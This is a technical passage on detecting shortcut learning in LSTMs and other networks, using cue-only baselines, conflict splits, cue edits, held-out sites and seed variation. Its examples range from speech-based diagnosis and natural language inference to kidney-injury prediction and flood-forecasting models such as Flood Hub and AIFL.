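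### Which approach is worth the effort

For an LSTM that reads text or other discrete symbols, query-based extraction is a good place to start. It needs only the network, the list of symbols and two labelled examples, and it may find unsuspected errors in a few minutes. It works best when a person can see at once that an answer is wrong, as when the network accepts an email address without an @ sign. With medical recordings, a counterexample may be a sound that no patient would make, and a doctor may not know the right label.

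A fixed-point search suits audio and sensor data better, and it is mostly automatic. It can reveal a cue that the network adds up over time if the examiner ranks the inputs and multiplies by the final weights. It is less likely to reveal a cue that acts only in combination with others, because the linear approximation treats each input's effect separately and then adds them up.

Reading channels and weights gives the fullest explanation but takes the most work. The Sokoban analysis built on several earlier studies of the same type of network and still left 21 channels unlabeled. For an LSTM without a spatial layout, this method is worth the effort only after another method has identified a few units or directions to examine. A sparse autoencoder can supply such directions, but each one then needs a label, a test of that label and an intervention, and the examiner should train the autoencoder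 with several seeds.

None of the studies of sentiment, Sokoban or matrix memories planted a spurious cue to see whether the method would find it, so it is unknown how often these methods would catch a real shortcut. A tidy mechanism that omits the suspected cue is therefore a weak reason to trust the network.

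## Testing for shortcuts by changing the data

An examiner can also leave the network closed, change the data, and see what happens to the predictions. Such tests need no access to the hidden units, and they measure a shortcut in wrong predictions rather than in weights or attributions. A full test has six steps:

1. List the cues that could predict the label without causing it, such as the recording site, the time, the order of the cases, their length and the recording conditions.
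2. Train a model on each suspect cue alone.
3. Compare the network's accuracy where the cue agrees with the label and where the two conflict.
4. Edit the cue, hold everything else fixed, and compare the predictions.
5. Test the network on sites and periods that supplied no training data.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on networks trained from other random seeds.

### Listing the cues and training on each one alone

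The best way to find cues is to look at how people collected the data. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a breast cancer competition whose organisers had left the patients' ID numbers in the data. The numbers were highly correlated with whether a tumour was malignant, which medical knowledge would not have led anyone to suspect.

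A cue-only model is a model that learns to predict the label from a suspect cue and nothing else. For the clinic's recordings, the examiner could train several:

| Suspect cue | What the cue-only model receives |
|---|---|
| Room or microphone | The silences between words |
| Time | The date and hour of the recording |
| Order | The recording's position in the day's session |
| Length | The number of frames |
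| Speaker | Age, sex and accent |

If a model that sees only the cue does better on held-out cases than always guessing the most common label, the cue predicts the label in these data. In the example network's data, a model that sees only the marker is right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network may not use every cue in its data, so cue-only models are mainly useful for deciding which cues to examine with more demanding tests.

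The last row of the table needs different treatment because a disease may really be more common in some groups of people. Ferrer and colleagues recommend comparing an audio system with the model given only the speakers' traits, rather than with chance. If age and sex alone give 75% accuracy, an LSTM that scores 76% may have learned little more than how to guess age and sex from a voice.

### Classifiers that see half of a sentence pair

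The best-known cue-only models come from natural language inference. In this task, a system is given two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to determine the answer.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence in both directions, on only the hypothesis from each sentence pair. On SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 pairs, the model was right 69.0% of the time. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%, and the best system with access to both sentences scored 89.3%. The hypothesis-only model did better than always giving the most common label on six of ten datasets. On one of them it scored 86.6%, above the best published result with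 both sentences, which was 80.6%.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced the cues to the crowd workers who wrote the sentences. The workers saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence, called a hypothesis, for each label. A quick way to contradict a caption is to negate something, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a purpose or other detail, which made the sentences longer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral. The instructions may have made things worse, because their example of an implied sentence contained "animals" and "outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of that label.

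The test began with LSTMs and is still used with newer models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies it by giving the hypothesis to ELECTRA, a transformer.

### Diagnosing people from their silences

Cutting the speech out of a recording is the equivalent of hiding the premise. Liu and colleagues did this with the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of recordings for detecting Alzheimer's disease, in which people describe a picture. They joined the silences in each recording and trained wav2vec 2.0, a transformer for speech, to predict the diagnosis from the result. They did the same with a Mandarin collection and with two challenge datasets, ADReSS and ADReSSo, whose organisers had already removed noise from Pitt recordings and evened out the volume.

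| Recordings | Accuracy on full recordings | Accuracy on silences alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt corpus, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt corpus, cleaned by Liu and colleagues | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin collection | 81.0% | 57.3% |

Near-perfect accuracy on silence leaves little doubt that the background sound of the Pitt recordings reveals the diagnosis. This is a real example of the clinic's hum, in a corpus that Liu and colleagues found cited in 543 papers. Cleaning removed most of the cue, but perhaps not all of it. Ferrer and colleagues point out that even if accuracy on the silences were at chance, the parts with speech could still contain a cue.

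Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, extended the test to five more collections. They trained a standard classifier based on decision trees on acoustic features of the first second, of the silences and of the full recording. These are their F1 scores with features from wav2vec 2.0:

| Collection | Prediction | First second | Silences | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
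| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that classifiers often do at least as well on silence as on full audio. The evidence is uneven and is strongest for TORGO, a collection of recordings of speakers with and without dysarthria, a loss of muscle control that affects speech. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, had already found that most leading dysarthria classifiers did as well on TORGO's non-speech segments as on its speech, or considerably better.

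The depression scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because about 76% of the participants were not depressed and a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would get an F1 score of about 0.66. On MDVR-KCL, classification from silence was much worse than from full audio with these features, but it reached 0.87 with another feature set and noise reduction. That collection has 37 speakers, so a test set with a fifth of them has about seven people, and its score can vary widely by chance. UCLASS includes only people who stutter, so its results show that the recordings reveal the site, but not that any diagnosis depends on it.

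A model can use the length of a silence as a shortcut. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) studied a standard dataset for telling real speech from computer-generated speech. The real recordings tended to have longer silences at the start and end. Models given only the duration of the opening silence reached up to 85% accuracy.

### Where the cue and the label conflict

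Suppose cue-only models have put the marker at the top of the list. The cheapest test of the network itself is the split by agreement that gave 100% and 80% for the example network. In 1,000 cases, those figures come from these counts:

| Marker and label | Cases | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 950 | 0 | 100% |
| Conflict | 50 | 10 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

If the network made its errors at random, the chance of all ten falling among the 50 conflicting cases would be about 4 in 100 trillion. The size of the effect is less certain, because 50 cases give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89% for accuracy on conflicting cases. A sample of 100 test cases would contain only about five conflicts, and a third of such samples would contain no errors.

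Gururangan and colleagues made this comparison for natural language inference. They called a test case easy if a classifier that saw only the hypothesis got it right, and hard if it didn't. ESIM, a system built on LSTMs, scored 85.8% on the whole SNLI test set, 92.6% on the easy cases and 71.3% on the hard ones. The hard cases made up about a third of the test set but accounted for about two thirds of ESIM's errors. *HypoNLI* (2020) reports that its hard sets, which were chosen by the cues themselves, were more challenging than those of Gururangan and colleagues.

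A gap like this can also arise because the conflicting cases are more difficult. A network that ignores the marker might get all clear cases and 90% of faint ones right. If faint cases made up 20% of the agreeing group but 60% of the conflicting group, it would score 98% on the first and 94% on the second, and would appear to use a shortcut. The hard SNLI cases could well differ from the easy ones in this way, since sentences with obvious wording may also be simpler to judge. The examiner can match the two groups on difficulty, or check whether a network trained without the cue shows the same gap.

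### Editing the cue

Editing avoids the problem of some cases being harder than others because each edited case is compared with its original. It also works when the marker agrees with the label in every available case, leaving no conflicting cases to score.

In the example network, the examiner reverses the marker in all 1,000 cases and leaves the evidence alone. The score moves by 0.8 every time. The prediction changes only in the 200 faint cases, of which 190 become wrong and 10 become right, so accuracy falls from 99% to 81%. In the version with equal final weights, nothing changes. The examiner should record the change in score as well as the number of changed predictions, because the score also moves in the 800 clear cases while their predictions stay the same. On a test set with only clear evidence, counting changed predictions alone would suggest that the network doesn't react to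 the marker.

With real recordings, adding a cue is usually easier than removing one. The examiner can record the hum in the patients' room while it is empty and mix it into the healthy volunteers' recordings. If the network then classifies more volunteers as ill, the cause may be that particular hum or added noise in general. The examiner can distinguish these explanations by repeating the test with equally loud noise from a third room.

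Another test removes the real evidence and leaves the cue in place. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the participants' speech in the Pitt corpus, with the interviewer cut out, and then tested it on the interviewer's voice. It predicted the participant's diagnosis with 83.1% accuracy. Because this model was trained on speech, the result is better evidence about ordinary speech models than a result from a model trained on silence. Interviewers may speak differently to someone with dementia, so their speech could contain some genuine evidence of the diagnosis. But the same test on the Mandarin recordings gave 64.1% accuracy, not far above the score of about 59% for always answering "healthy".

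### New sites, new periods and new orderings

Editing the data tests only the cues that someone has listed. Testing on data from a new hospital changes the room, the microphone and the staff's habits all at once, along with cues that nobody thought to list. However, if accuracy drops, it is unclear which change caused the drop, and the patients may differ too.

The new data must also break the cue, which new data doesn't always do. In one study, an LSTM used electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings of electrical activity at the scalp to identify which of forty kinds of object a person was looking at, with a reported accuracy of 82.9%. The experimenters had shown all the pictures of one kind in a single block, and took training and test samples from the same blocks. According to *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2020), the signal drifts slowly over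 a session, so the LSTM could have learned when each picture appeared instead of what it showed.

Ahmed and colleagues recorded one person's responses to 40,000 picture presentations in random order, 20 times as much data as in the original experiments. The same LSTM design, slightly modified, was 2.2% accurate, where chance is 2.5%. The best of five classifiers reached 5.1%. Another team had tried to solve the problem by testing on a separate session, but showed the pictures in the same order both times. Ahmed and colleagues report that this still inflates accuracy, which falls to chance when the two sessions use different orders.

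In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), the researchers behind the original EEG work disputed the size of the effect. They used a version of the cue-only model, showing pictures in random order but labelling them by block, so that a classifier could succeed only by using when each picture was shown. This inflated accuracy by less than 10%, while their critics had found about 50%. They also argued that showing mixed pictures in rapid succession suppresses the brain's response, so a classifier's failure on random orderings proves little.

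That last objection is weaker against the 40,000 presentations, where each picture appeared for two seconds with a one-second gap. The strength of the clock may well vary between laboratories. But if an LSTM can't beat chance with 20 times the data, there is little reason to believe that the 82.9% came from recognising objects.

Length is another property to hold out. Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, trained LSTMs to choose the right closing bracket in strings with two types of bracket. The networks were trained only on strings where the distance back to the matching bracket was 2, 6, 10 and so on, then tested on the distances in between. An LSTM that had learned to match brackets should make no more errors at a distance of 8 than at 6 or 10. With ten hidden units, however, the error rate was on average 5.4 times higher at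 the new distances, and 5.9 times higher when the researchers held out nesting depths instead. At distances beyond the training range, the networks did much worse or failed completely.

### Equally good networks that fail differently

The last step is to repeat the tests on networks trained from other random seeds. Sennhauser and Berwick ran their tests 100 times, and even the best result on new distances was worse than almost all the results on familiar ones. If every seed fails in the same way, the problem is in the data or the design, and choosing a better run won't fix it.

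In other cases, results differ across seeds. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2022, first released in 2020). These models may rely on different cues.

Two versions of the example network, trained from different seeds, show how this can stay hidden. Suppose one outputs s + 0.4m and the other s + 0.9m. Both are wrong only when the evidence is faint and the marker conflicts with it, so they make identical predictions on the training data and reach 99% accuracy. At a second clinic, a poorer microphone weakens all the evidence by 40% and the marker is random. The first network's accuracy there is 90%, while the second follows the marker in every case and gets 50%.

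D'Amour and colleagues studied this in a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Using the hospital records of 703,782 patients, they trained 15 recurrent networks, with five random seeds for each of three cell types (the LSTM and two other gated designs). They scored each network by the area under the precision-recall curve, normalised to allow for how rare the injury is. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of injuries that the model detects. The scores ranged from 34.59 to 36.61, close enough that most teams would have accepted any of the networks.

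D'Amour and colleagues then ran stress tests because they suspected that the networks used the hospital's routines as well as the patient's condition. Doctors diagnose the injury from blood tests for creatinine, and hospitals order tests in daily patterns, so the time of day and the choice of tests can carry information about the label. These routines may differ at another hospital. The researchers shifted the time of day in the test records, and in a further test they removed laboratory tests.

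Shifting the time barely changed the overall scores, which ranged from 34.74 to 36.21. With laboratory tests removed, they ranged from 33.46 to 35.21, about a point lower at each end. The networks' disagreement is easier to see within each part of the day, where the spread of scores was 1.14 to 1.22 points on the original records, 1.40 to 1.64 after the time shift, and 1.64 to 1.96 with tests removed. Removing tests thus left the spread about half again as wide as on the original records, and a hospital with different habits might produce such data.

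These average effects are small, but the changes in individual decisions are more worrying. D'Amour and colleagues took two LSTMs that differed only in their random seed and noted every decision that changed between "at risk" and "not at risk" when they altered the records. The two networks changed different numbers of decisions in each direction, and mostly for different patients or at different times. Whether a patient triggers an alarm could therefore depend on the random seed used in training, and the overall score would not show this.

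The researchers caution that both cues are partly physiological, because kidney function varies over the day and laboratory results reflect the state of a patient's body. A network that lost no accuracy when the cues changed might therefore be ignoring real evidence, which limits what the study shows about shortcuts. The growing disagreement between networks trained from different seeds is stronger evidence than the loss of accuracy, because it shows that the training data did not determine how much weight these cues should get.

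D'Amour and colleagues sort stress tests into three kinds, which match the steps above. A stratified test scores parts of the data separately, as in the comparison of agreement and conflict and in later work that found a kidney model performed worse in women. A shifted test uses data from a different distribution, and a contrastive test edits single inputs. They also retrained the networks without the timestamp, but this was an attempt to repair the networks rather than test them.

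Five seeds per design are enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If one run in five picks up a harmful shortcut, there is a 33% chance that none of five runs will show it, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Testing other seeds also can't replace testing the network that the clinic will use.

### Detectors for time series and audio

Listing cues by hand is slow and depends on the examiner's imagination, so researchers have tried to automate it. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, look for a single time step that dominates a model. For each class c and step t, they average the gradient of the loss with respect to the input over all n training cases of that class, and ignore the sign of the result:

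```
δ(t, c) = | average over class c of ∂loss/∂x_t |
SAG(c)  = (largest δ over all steps) / (sum of δ over all steps)
```

The detector reports a shortcut when a score exceeds 0.15. To test the detector, the researchers added a spike to the first step of every training case in one class and left the test data unchanged. On a dataset of hand movements, this cut a network's test accuracy from 90% to 49%. Across 24 datasets where the spike had clearly lowered accuracy, the detector flagged the class with the spike in 19. It flagged nothing in the 24 networks trained without a spike. In four of the spiked datasets, it also flagged the class that had no spike.

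The networks were convolutional, so nobody knows yet how the score behaves on an LSTM. Ibarra and colleagues' score detects spikes well, but it doesn't detect shortcuts in general. It misses a steady hum because, as on the attribution plot, the hum is spread too thinly: each of 200 frames gets a share of 0.005, far below 0.15. The score could also wrongly flag a class that really does depend on one moment, such as a single abnormal heartbeat at a fixed position.

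Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, look for cues that a person can name. Their method silences 100-millisecond segments of a clip, measures how the prediction changes, and keeps the most important tenth of the segments. Six audio-language models describe the kept segments. A language model then identifies descriptions that recur within a class, and the method keeps a concept if at least three of the six models support it.

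They tested it on five sounds, each paired with a background cue. For each pair, one classifier trained on clips in which the cue always accompanied the target sound, and another on clips without the cue. The table gives the recall of both (averaged over target and non-target clips) on test clips with and without the cue:

| Target and cue | Trained with the cue: cue present → absent | Trained without the cue: cue present → absent |
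|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 → 0.868 | 0.801 → 0.899 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 → 0.797 | 0.821 → 0.856 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 → 0.713 | 0.845 → 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 → 0.767 | 0.813 → 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 → 0.579 | 0.829 → 0.829 |

Bolaños and colleagues count a shortcut as learned if recall drops significantly in the middle column, which happened for every pair except the dog and the clock. The right-hand column helps show whether some clips are simply harder to classify. A classifier that had never trained on wind still did better on the windy bird clips, by 0.083, so nearly half of the 0.176 drop for birds may come from the clips themselves. For applause, the classifier trained without laughter did worse on the laughter clips, so the case for a learned shortcut is stronger than the drop of 0.075 suggests.

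The method identified three of the four learned shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. For the classifier that relied on wind, it produced only "continuous sound". An examiner who listened to the clips might work out that the sound was wind, but steady background noise is the kind of shortcut the clinic has to worry about. As in the time-series study, the classifiers were not recurrent, but this method needs only a classifier's outputs, so it could run on an LSTM without modification.

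### Unlisted cues and unrealistic edits

Every test in steps 2 to 4 starts from a list of cues, so it misses any cue that isn't on the list. Methods that search a network's errors for patterns don't fully solve this problem. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, point out that these methods work only if the held-out data contain counterexamples, which is rare outside benchmarks built for the purpose.

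Their own method, BEE, finds the cues in a classifier's weights instead. The weights for each class start at the position of the class's name in a space shared by pictures and words. After training, BEE lists the unrelated concepts that the weights have moved towards. In one image classifier, the weights for "fire truck" had moved towards firemen. That classifier recognised all 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl, but when the pictures also contained firemen, it recognised only 5.3% and labelled 93.4% as fire trucks. BEE needs a space shared by inputs and words, and an LSTM trained on sensor readings or medical recordings doesn't have one.

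An examiner can also miss a cue that is on the list if the data contain it twice. Suppose the example network reads the marker from two places, such as the hum and the microphone's frequency response, with a weight of 0.2 each. If the examiner reverses only the hum, the two copies cancel and the score becomes s. Every prediction is then right, so the hum seems harmless. Editing the cues together as well as one at a time would expose the shortcut.

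Edits that produce unnatural inputs cause the opposite error. When Müller and colleagues trimmed the silences from their speech data, the equal error rate of RawNet2, an established detector of generated speech, rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. Müller and colleagues took the rise as a sign that earlier detectors had partly relied on the length of the silence.

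In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023), all the detectors got much worse on speech without silences, even after retraining on such speech. This may be partly because the proportion of silence really does differ between human and generated speech. The researchers also found that cutting out the silences and joining up the rest destroys the connection between speech and silence, which some detectors need to recognise certain generators. Worse performance after trimming can therefore come from a lost shortcut, lost evidence or a damaged recording.

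The kidney records raise the same question, since shifting the clock produces patients whose routine tests happen at hours when hospital staff would not order them. As with ablation, it helps to compare the edit with an equally large edit to something irrelevant. Removing problematic examples from the data can also create a new shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting every contradiction containing "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels.

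Where possible, it is safest to make the change before recording. The clinic can ask twenty healthy volunteers and twenty patients to read the same sentences in both rooms. This gives a pair of recordings for each person that differ in little besides the room, with no need to edit the sound.

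## What shortcuts do in deployed river and hospital models

LSTMs now generate public flood forecasts, so a shortcut learned by one of these models could affect a real warning. River models are easier to check than medical ones because hydrologists know how a river should respond to many changes in the weather. For example, a warm day without rain should not raise a river that has no snow or ice to melt.

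### Flood Hub and AIFL

Google's Flood Hub, which forecasts floods on rivers around the world, currently runs on an upgraded LSTM, according to *The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026). *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, an April 2026 preprint by Cohen, Amira and colleagues, describes this second version. The model has two LSTM layers of 512 units each and takes 365 days of weather as input. The first layer processes the weather up to the present. The second takes the weather forecast and the first layer's hidden state, and predicts the river's flow up to seven days ahead.

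The network also receives 92 fixed descriptions of each river basin. Some describe slopes and soils, while others give economic output, night-time lights and road density. This second group could carry real information about dams and water use, or it could simply identify the region, so these inputs are worth checking as possible shortcuts.

Hydrologists usually score such models by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

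```
NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the observed flow from its mean)
```

A perfect model has an NSE of 1, and a model that always predicts the average flow has an NSE of 0. For the current day, Flood Hub's second version has a median NSE of 0.83 in basins whose earlier flow records were in the training data. When Cohen and colleagues withheld a basin's records entirely, the median drop in NSE was 0.12. This is the test on new sites from the previous section, and it shows that part of the model's skill depends on training with the river's own records.

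Input from GraphCast, an AI weather model, widened that gap. Without it, the median loss in unfamiliar basins was only 0.07. GraphCast improved the forecasts in both kinds of basin, but more in the familiar ones. This suggests looking for a shortcut in how the model uses the GraphCast input, but doesn't identify one.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has developed a simpler model. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *AIFL*, describe a single LSTM layer that works over a 180-day window, the last ten days of which are the forecast. They first trained it on 18,588 basins with reanalysis data, which reconstruct past weather partly from observations. They then trained it further on archived weather forecasts, because forecasts have errors and biases that reanalysis does not, so a model trained only on reanalysis would face a distribution shift as soon as it was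 deployed.

AIFL is not yet known to be in operational use. In August 2026, Taccari and colleagues said it was designed to be integrated into ECMWF's real-time forecasting, and presented it as a complement to the centre's existing global flood system, which uses conventional hydrological models. In tests on data from 2021 to 2024, AIFL raised no false alarms for floods up to the 50-year flood, but it missed some real floods, particularly the rarest. It matched or beat Google's model at 43% of the more than 1,200 stations common to both.

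All these scores measure how closely predicted flow matches observed flow. They don't show whether the model responds to rain, heat and snow as a river does.

### Rivers that rise on warm days

Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, studied 672 North American catchments where an LSTM predicted the flow well. They extracted the model's response to an isolated pulse of rain, temperature or potential evapotranspiration (PET). PET is the amount of water that the air and plants would draw from the land if there were always enough of it.

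In its simplest form, such an impulse response compares two predictions:

```
response after k days = (flow on day t+k with the pulse − flow on day t+k without it) / size of pulse
```

Suppose a model predicts flows of 2.00, 1.90 and 1.81 millimetres a day over three dry days. An examiner makes the first day 5 °C warmer, changes nothing else, and gets 2.05, 1.98 and 1.85. Dividing the increases by 5 gives responses of 0.010, 0.016 and 0.008 millimetres a day per degree. All three are positive, so the model has predicted extra water from warming alone. Bayati and colleagues allowed the responses to vary with time and with the size of the input change, since a real river responds differently when the ground is already wet.

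In over 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature went with higher predicted flow, even without rainfall. The rise also made the predicted flow respond faster. In catchments fed mainly by snow, the LSTM frequently used potential evapotranspiration (PET) as a stand-in for snowmelt, so it predicted higher flow when PET was higher.

The seasons could teach a network both of these responses. In a place with a warm wet season, high temperatures and high flows occur together, although heat by itself dries the land. Let T be the temperature and W the wetness of the ground, both measured from their yearly averages, and suppose that

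```
flow = W − 0.2 T        what heat and wetness really do
W    = 0.6 T            what the seasons do, on average
flow = 0.4 T            what a model sees if it cannot measure W
```

Temperature's effect has changed sign, as the marker's did in the correlation for the example network's second cell. An LSTM can estimate W from past rainfall, but rainfall data contain errors, so temperature still helps to predict the flow. The snow result has a similar explanation, since PET rises with sunshine and warmth in spring, when the snow also melts.

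Bayati and colleagues list other plausible causes but don't claim to have isolated one. These include missing inputs, training's bias towards simple rules, and mixing different kinds of river in one training set. Mixing could matter because warmth raises snow-fed rivers, and a network trained on all the rivers together might apply that response to rivers that aren't fed by snow.

The 70% calls for some caution because a catchment fed mainly by rain may still have a little snow, so some of the positive responses could be correct. A pulse of heat with no change in sunshine, humidity or rain is also an artificial input, with the same drawbacks as the unrealistic edits discussed in the previous section. Still, the model predicted all of the rain-fed catchments well while making this kind of error in most of them, which is strong evidence that its accuracy didn't depend on getting the response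 to heat right.

The shortcut does little harm until temperatures depart from their usual seasonal pattern, and then it becomes dangerous.

### Warming the historical record

Climate change is such a case, and people would like to use these models to estimate future water supplies. Sungwook Wi and Scott Steinschneider tested how LSTMs respond by running them on historical weather with up to 4 °C added to every temperature and rainfall unchanged.

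Their first test, published in 2022, used an LSTM trained on 15 basins in California. On past data it had an average NSE of 0.86, against 0.79 for the best of three conventional models, which calculate flow from equations for snow, soil water and evaporation. Under warming, all three conventional models predicted less water per year in every basin, because more water evaporates, but the LSTM predicted more water in 6 of the 15.

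A second LSTM, trained on 531 basins across the United States, predicted an increase in 27 of them, or about 5%. Some of those increases may be right, since 17 of the 27 contain permanent snow or ice that would melt. But the snow or ice covered more than 1% of the area in only nine basins.

Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, then asked whether an LSTM gets the size of the loss right. They calculated PET for 212 basins around the Great Lakes with two formulas. The Hamon formula uses temperature as its only weather variable, while the Priestley–Taylor formula also uses the energy arriving at the surface. The two give nearly the same values for the historical climate. With 4 °C of warming and unchanged sunshine, the Hamon values are about 16% higher, and hydrologists generally consider them too high.

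A model that uses PET to work out evaporation should therefore predict a smaller loss of flow with the Priestley–Taylor values. These are the median losses:

| Model | PET from temperature alone | PET from the energy budget |
|---|---|---|
| Three conventional models | 17% to 25% | 6% to 9% |
| LSTM | about the same as with the other formula | 20% |

The LSTM took potential evapotranspiration (PET) as an input but hardly responded to it. It had learned to estimate evaporation from temperature, which works in the historical record because hot days and high PET coincide.

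The national LSTM, which receives sunshine and temperature but not PET, predicted an even larger loss of about 25% in 29 Great Lakes basins. Wi and Steinschneider found a likely reason by comparing pairs of American basins with almost equal rainfall. When one basin was 4 °C warmer than the other, it had about 20% less flow and about 20% more PET, but it also received about 9% more sunshine. If temperature rises by 4 °C and sunshine stays the same, PET increases by only about 11.5%. The network appears to have learned the combined effect of warmth and sunshine, then applied all of it when only the temperature rose. The two are hard to separate in the data because daily temperature and sunshine have a median correlation of 0.85.

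The national LSTM had trained on basins far to the south of the Great Lakes and still overestimated the loss. This is evidence against the explanation that 4 °C of warming just takes the network outside its training range. When the researchers also changed the fixed descriptions of each basin's climate to match the warming, the Great Lakes LSTM and two variants of it predicted unrealistic gains of water in 15% to 40% of basins, which does look like a training-range problem. The national LSTM stayed stable, presumably because it had trained on a much wider range of climates.

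Wi and Steinschneider acknowledge that their test breaks the normal relation between temperature and the other inputs, and that any machine learning model may do worse on such data. No one can check the predictions against observations, so the comparison depends on the conventional models being roughly right about evaporation. Those models' predictions differ considerably in other respects, such as low flows, where even the direction of change varies. The finding that the LSTM ignored PET is more secure than the claim that 20% is too much, because it only requires comparing the LSTM's predictions with each other.

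Bayati and colleagues found that heat raised the flow, which also seems to conflict with these results. But they measured the response to a short pulse of heat, while the warming tests raised the temperature for years, and the same LSTM could respond to these in opposite ways. Two LSTMs trained on different rivers could also respond in opposite ways, as the Californian and Great Lakes models did.

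### Floods larger than those in training

The evidence is more favourable for extreme floods, where hydrologists had long suspected that data-driven models would fail. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, trained an LSTM on 498 American basins, using only years in which the largest flow was no bigger than a five-year flood, which has a 20% chance of being exceeded in any given year. They then tested it on years with larger floods.

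They compared it with the Sacramento model, a conventional model fitted to the same years, and with the US National Water Model. The LSTM had smaller average errors in peak flow than the Sacramento model for floods of every size. It also beat the National Water Model on floods with return periods of 5 to 25 years and over 100 years, but did slightly worse between 25 and 100 years. The National Water Model had an advantage because its developers had not left extreme years out of its calibration. The results for floods above 100 years rest on only 84 cases. The journal has since added a corrigendum, which it asks readers to read before the article and which is the better source for exact figures.

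The result is good evidence that an LSTM can predict a flood larger than any in its training data for the same river. It is weaker evidence for floods larger than any in the entire training set, because the researchers defined an extreme separately for each basin and trained one network on all of them. The network may have learned what an extreme flood in a dry basin looks like from ordinary floods in wet basins.

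There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble further out. Because the hidden state stays between −1 and 1, a final layer that computes a weighted sum has a ceiling:

```
highest possible prediction = b + |w_1| + |w_2| + ... + |w_n|
```

With 64 units and weights of 0.3, the highest possible output is b + 19.2, however much rain falls. The practical limit is lower because the gates saturate first. A weighted input of 4 opens a gate to 0.982, and doubling the input to 8 raises that only to 0.9997. Baste and colleagues (2025) fed artificial rainstorms to an LSTM and found that the predicted flow levelled off even before the rainfall exceeded the historical maximum. They traced this to saturated gates. The formula doesn't apply directly to Flood Hub, whose network predicts a probability distribution instead of a single flow.

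A network can predict a flood's peak well and still have the wrong response to heat, because heat, sunshine, season and rain keep their usual relations in the real weather around a flood. Skill in predicting floods is therefore not evidence against the temperature shortcut.

Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, describes a test that could settle more of this. It uses a river's measurements to estimate how flow responds to rainfall, then compares that with the same estimate made from the LSTM's predictions. This checks the LSTM against the river itself rather than a hydrologist's expectation. Kirchner's summary presents the method without results, so it doesn't support either side yet. He points out that conventional models need such tests too, since people also judge them almost entirely by how well they fit the observed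 flow.

### What this means for Flood Hub

None of these studies tested Flood Hub or AIFL. They used research LSTMs with different inputs and training data, both of which can change the shortcuts a network learns. Even two networks trained with the same procedure can differ, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their kidney models.

The tests are still worth running on Flood Hub and AIFL, because both receive temperature and solar radiation, the two inputs that the national LSTM failed to separate. But both forecast at most ten days ahead from real weather, which preserves most of the correlations that a shortcut relies on, so a temperature shortcut would probably do less damage in a flood forecast than in a projection for 2080. The place to look for errors would be unusual combinations, such as a heatwave in what is normally the wet season.

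Google has released code that outsiders can use to train a model of the same design on similar data. An examiner could apply warm pulses to such a copy within days. If several copies responded badly, that would be a strong warning about the design or the data. A good response would be weaker evidence about Flood Hub, because the deployed network has its own weights.

### A fault in the cell state at the start of the forecast

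A model can also give physically implausible forecasts without using any spurious cue. The first version of Google's model used one LSTM for past weather and another for forecast weather. At the start of the forecast, a small network converted the first LSTM's hidden and cell states into starting values for the second.

Cohen and colleagues report that this handover could cause a sudden jump in the predicted flow. They traced the jump to the second LSTM's cell state, which sometimes started outside the range in which it normally settled and drifted back over the first few days of the forecast. During those days, the predicted flow reflected the drift as well as the weather.

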